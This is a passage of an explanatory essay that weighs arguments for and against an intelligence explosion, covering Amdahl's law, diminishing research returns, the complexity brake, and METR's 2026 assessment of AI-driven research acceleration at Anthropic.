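The speed argument then no longer leads to infinite speed. If 1.8 of the original 18 months cannot be shortened, the first four doublings take 18, 9.9, 5.85 and 3.8 months. By month 36, computers are eight times as fast as at the start, rather than infinitely fast. But the doubling time keeps falling towards 1.8 months, and at that rate computers would become about 100 times faster every year. Amdahl's law therefore rules out a singularity in the strict sense, but not a period of extremely fast progress.

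With computer chips, the fixed share is probably much larger than a tenth, because faster thinking doesn't speed up physical steps such as the setting of concrete. A chip factory takes years to build, and a batch of advanced chips takes months to pass through it.

Better algorithms don't require a new factory, so recent versions of the argument are mostly about software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists several things that could still slow software progress. Researchers need good data and enough computing power to test their ideas, and some tasks may also depend on human judgement about which ideas are worth trying. The paper cites an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Better algorithms can reduce the computing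 power some experiments need, but faster thinking alone can't. One study of how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power was inconclusive.

AI may also improve only some of the algorithms involved. If two parts of the training process each use half the computing power, and AI reduces one part's use to almost nothing, training still needs about half as much computing power as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect these gains to come in "growth spurts", which end when the unimproved part uses most of the computing power.

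Anthropic says its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of that code has become the bottleneck, which the company described as a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

Writing eight times as much code doesn't mean doing eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa (2026) nevertheless calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. He also notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

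### When each doubling is harder than the last

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Suppose each doubling of speed requires c times as much research as the previous one. The researchers also work twice as fast after each doubling, so each doubling takes c/2 times as long as the one before.

If c is 1.5, the first three doublings take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, and the series ends after 72 months instead of 36. If c is exactly 2, every doubling takes 18 months and growth is exponential. If c is 3, the first three doublings take 18, 27 and 40.5 months, and progress slows. Progress therefore accelerates only while the difficulty of research grows more slowly than the researchers' speed.

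In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that research on intelligence gets much harder as it progresses. They called this the "complexity brake". The more scientists learn about a system like the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next advance, and the more they have to expand their theories. Faster computers would not remove this brake, because they don't supply the missing understanding.

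Kurzweil again cited the small size of the genome and added that software improves quickly. His example was a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

The complexity brake and Myers's objection about the genome are reasons to think that copying a brain is harder, but they don't rule out building AI in other ways. Kurzweil's example shows how far one kind of algorithm can improve, but it doesn't show that other kinds will improve as much or that the improvement can continue.

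In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued more broadly that ideas become harder to find, that progress runs into bottlenecks and physical limits, and that large increases in computing power often bring only modest gains in ability. One of his examples was the computer industry, where, by a widely cited estimate, doubling the density of chips now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

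That estimate is weaker evidence against the speed argument than it seems. Density doubled more than 20 times over the period, so each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before, which makes c 1.14, far below 2. If the researchers had been machines that became faster with every doubling, and nothing else had slowed them down, the series would have ended after 42 months instead of 36. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is a stronger objection, because chip research can't speed up that much while people have to build factories.

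His point about modest gains in ability is harder to assess, because the size of a gain depends on how we measure ability. A chess program may gain a similar number of rating points each time its speed doubles. This progress looks slow on the rating scale but rapid if we count games won against a fixed opponent. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by asking how much each improvement in AI speeds up research, so their answer does not depend on the scale they choose.

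For AI software, they assume the yearly tripling of algorithmic efficiency mentioned earlier and estimate that research effort also tripled each year. Each doubling of efficiency has therefore taken about twice as much research as the last, so c is 2, which is on the boundary. The feedback sustains itself only if doubling algorithmic efficiency produces AI that at least doubles the research effort.

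To test this, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. For the feedback to sustain itself, those points must double research effort, so each must add about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it was getting stronger.

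They call this a rough calculation, and it could be wrong in either direction. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and even a doubling would mean only about 4% per point. But they also cite a 2026 estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year, not threefold. If that is right and research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it.

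### Faster thinking and better thinking

In the speed argument, researchers become faster but no better at thinking. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes speed superintelligence, which does everything a human mind can do but much faster, from quality superintelligence, which is vastly better at thinking. Chalmers likewise does not count an increase in speed alone as an increase in intelligence.

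Speed doesn't supply a missing ability. The computer scientist Toby Walsh pointed out that a dog with a faster brain still wouldn't play chess. Similarly, faster versions of the agents that wrote the rejected conference papers would probably have produced the same poor papers sooner.

Walsh's example is less of a problem for the speed argument, because that argument assumes machines that can already do research. A good mathematician who thought 1,000 times faster would still be very useful. Speed can also partly make up for poor judgement, as it did for Deep Blue against Kasparov.

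Good's argument avoids Walsh's objection because each machine is better than the last, but continual improvement need not produce an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% more intelligent, that one designs a machine 5% more intelligent than itself, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, yet none becomes more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from an ultraintelligent machine, but Cunningham and colleagues argue that diminishing returns or bottlenecks could prevent it.

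Chalmers considered the two kinds of explosion independent but thought they would work well together. If each generation of machines were twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, ten generations would be 1,024 times as fast and 2.6 times as intelligent. But he didn't trust forecasts based on hardware trends. In 2010 he thought software was the biggest obstacle to human-level AI, and said he would be surprised to see it within 30 years.

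AI systems are getting faster, and there is some evidence that they are also getting better at research. Anthropic compared its models with its own researchers at deciding what to do next in a project. By the company's own figures, Claude models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. In published tests, models generally outperform people who have 8 to 40 hours to make a program more efficient, but they often fail at complicated debugging.

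An AI system could also become very good at improving AI without becoming equally good at other work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. A program can quickly check whether a new algorithm runs faster, but no program can quickly check a business strategy or a medical treatment. The result might be a burst of discoveries in mathematics and software while messier work improved much more slowly.

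### Whether AI research is speeding up

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic believed that AI was making its research much faster. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarises the company's August risk report, which concluded that research was not yet going twice as fast as it would without AI. This was Anthropic's own judgement. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the company's February report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

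METR then did its own investigation, spending 11 weeks between August and October interviewing staff and studying confidential data, including benchmark results for models that Anthropic had not released. Reuters' *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026) reports the main finding, that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.5 or 2.5. It limited the conclusion to well-specified tasks, and found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

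METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's uncertain estimate that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. In that case, progress without the additional help from AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, and that help multiplied the speed by about another 1.6. METR's finding that progress nearly doubled in speed is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in August that research had not doubled in speed.

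Much of the evidence of acceleration comes from unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that these models make it much less plausible that there was a single jump when Mythos appeared and otherwise no change in pace. Someone who looked only at released models could still argue for that explanation. He also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased their findings.

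Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers these informal polls unreliable. Even if the estimates were accurate, overall progress could be only 1.9 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, this would happen if about half the work had not sped up at all. It could also happen if the problems had become harder.

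METR's result also doesn't show that the feedback now sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining only if it would continue without more staff or computing power from outside, and AI companies have been adding both. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A company can make one large gain by using its models for research, and another by giving them far more computing power, without either gain leading to a bigger one. For a while, such gains would look like a self-sustaining acceleration. However, METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year.

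Better measurements would help tell them apart. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that benchmarks may not reflect how much research companies have automated. They propose tracking other quantities, such as the share of research spending that goes on capital instead of labour. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide their research budgets and what share of technical advances AI produces. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* cautions that researchers may struggle to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance, and that nearly all the useful data comes from what companies choose to release.

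The METR assessment had this problem too. Anthropic was allowed to remove confidential information before publication, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions and accepted that the redactions make them harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him explaining that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would risk giving other developers a roadmap for going faster.
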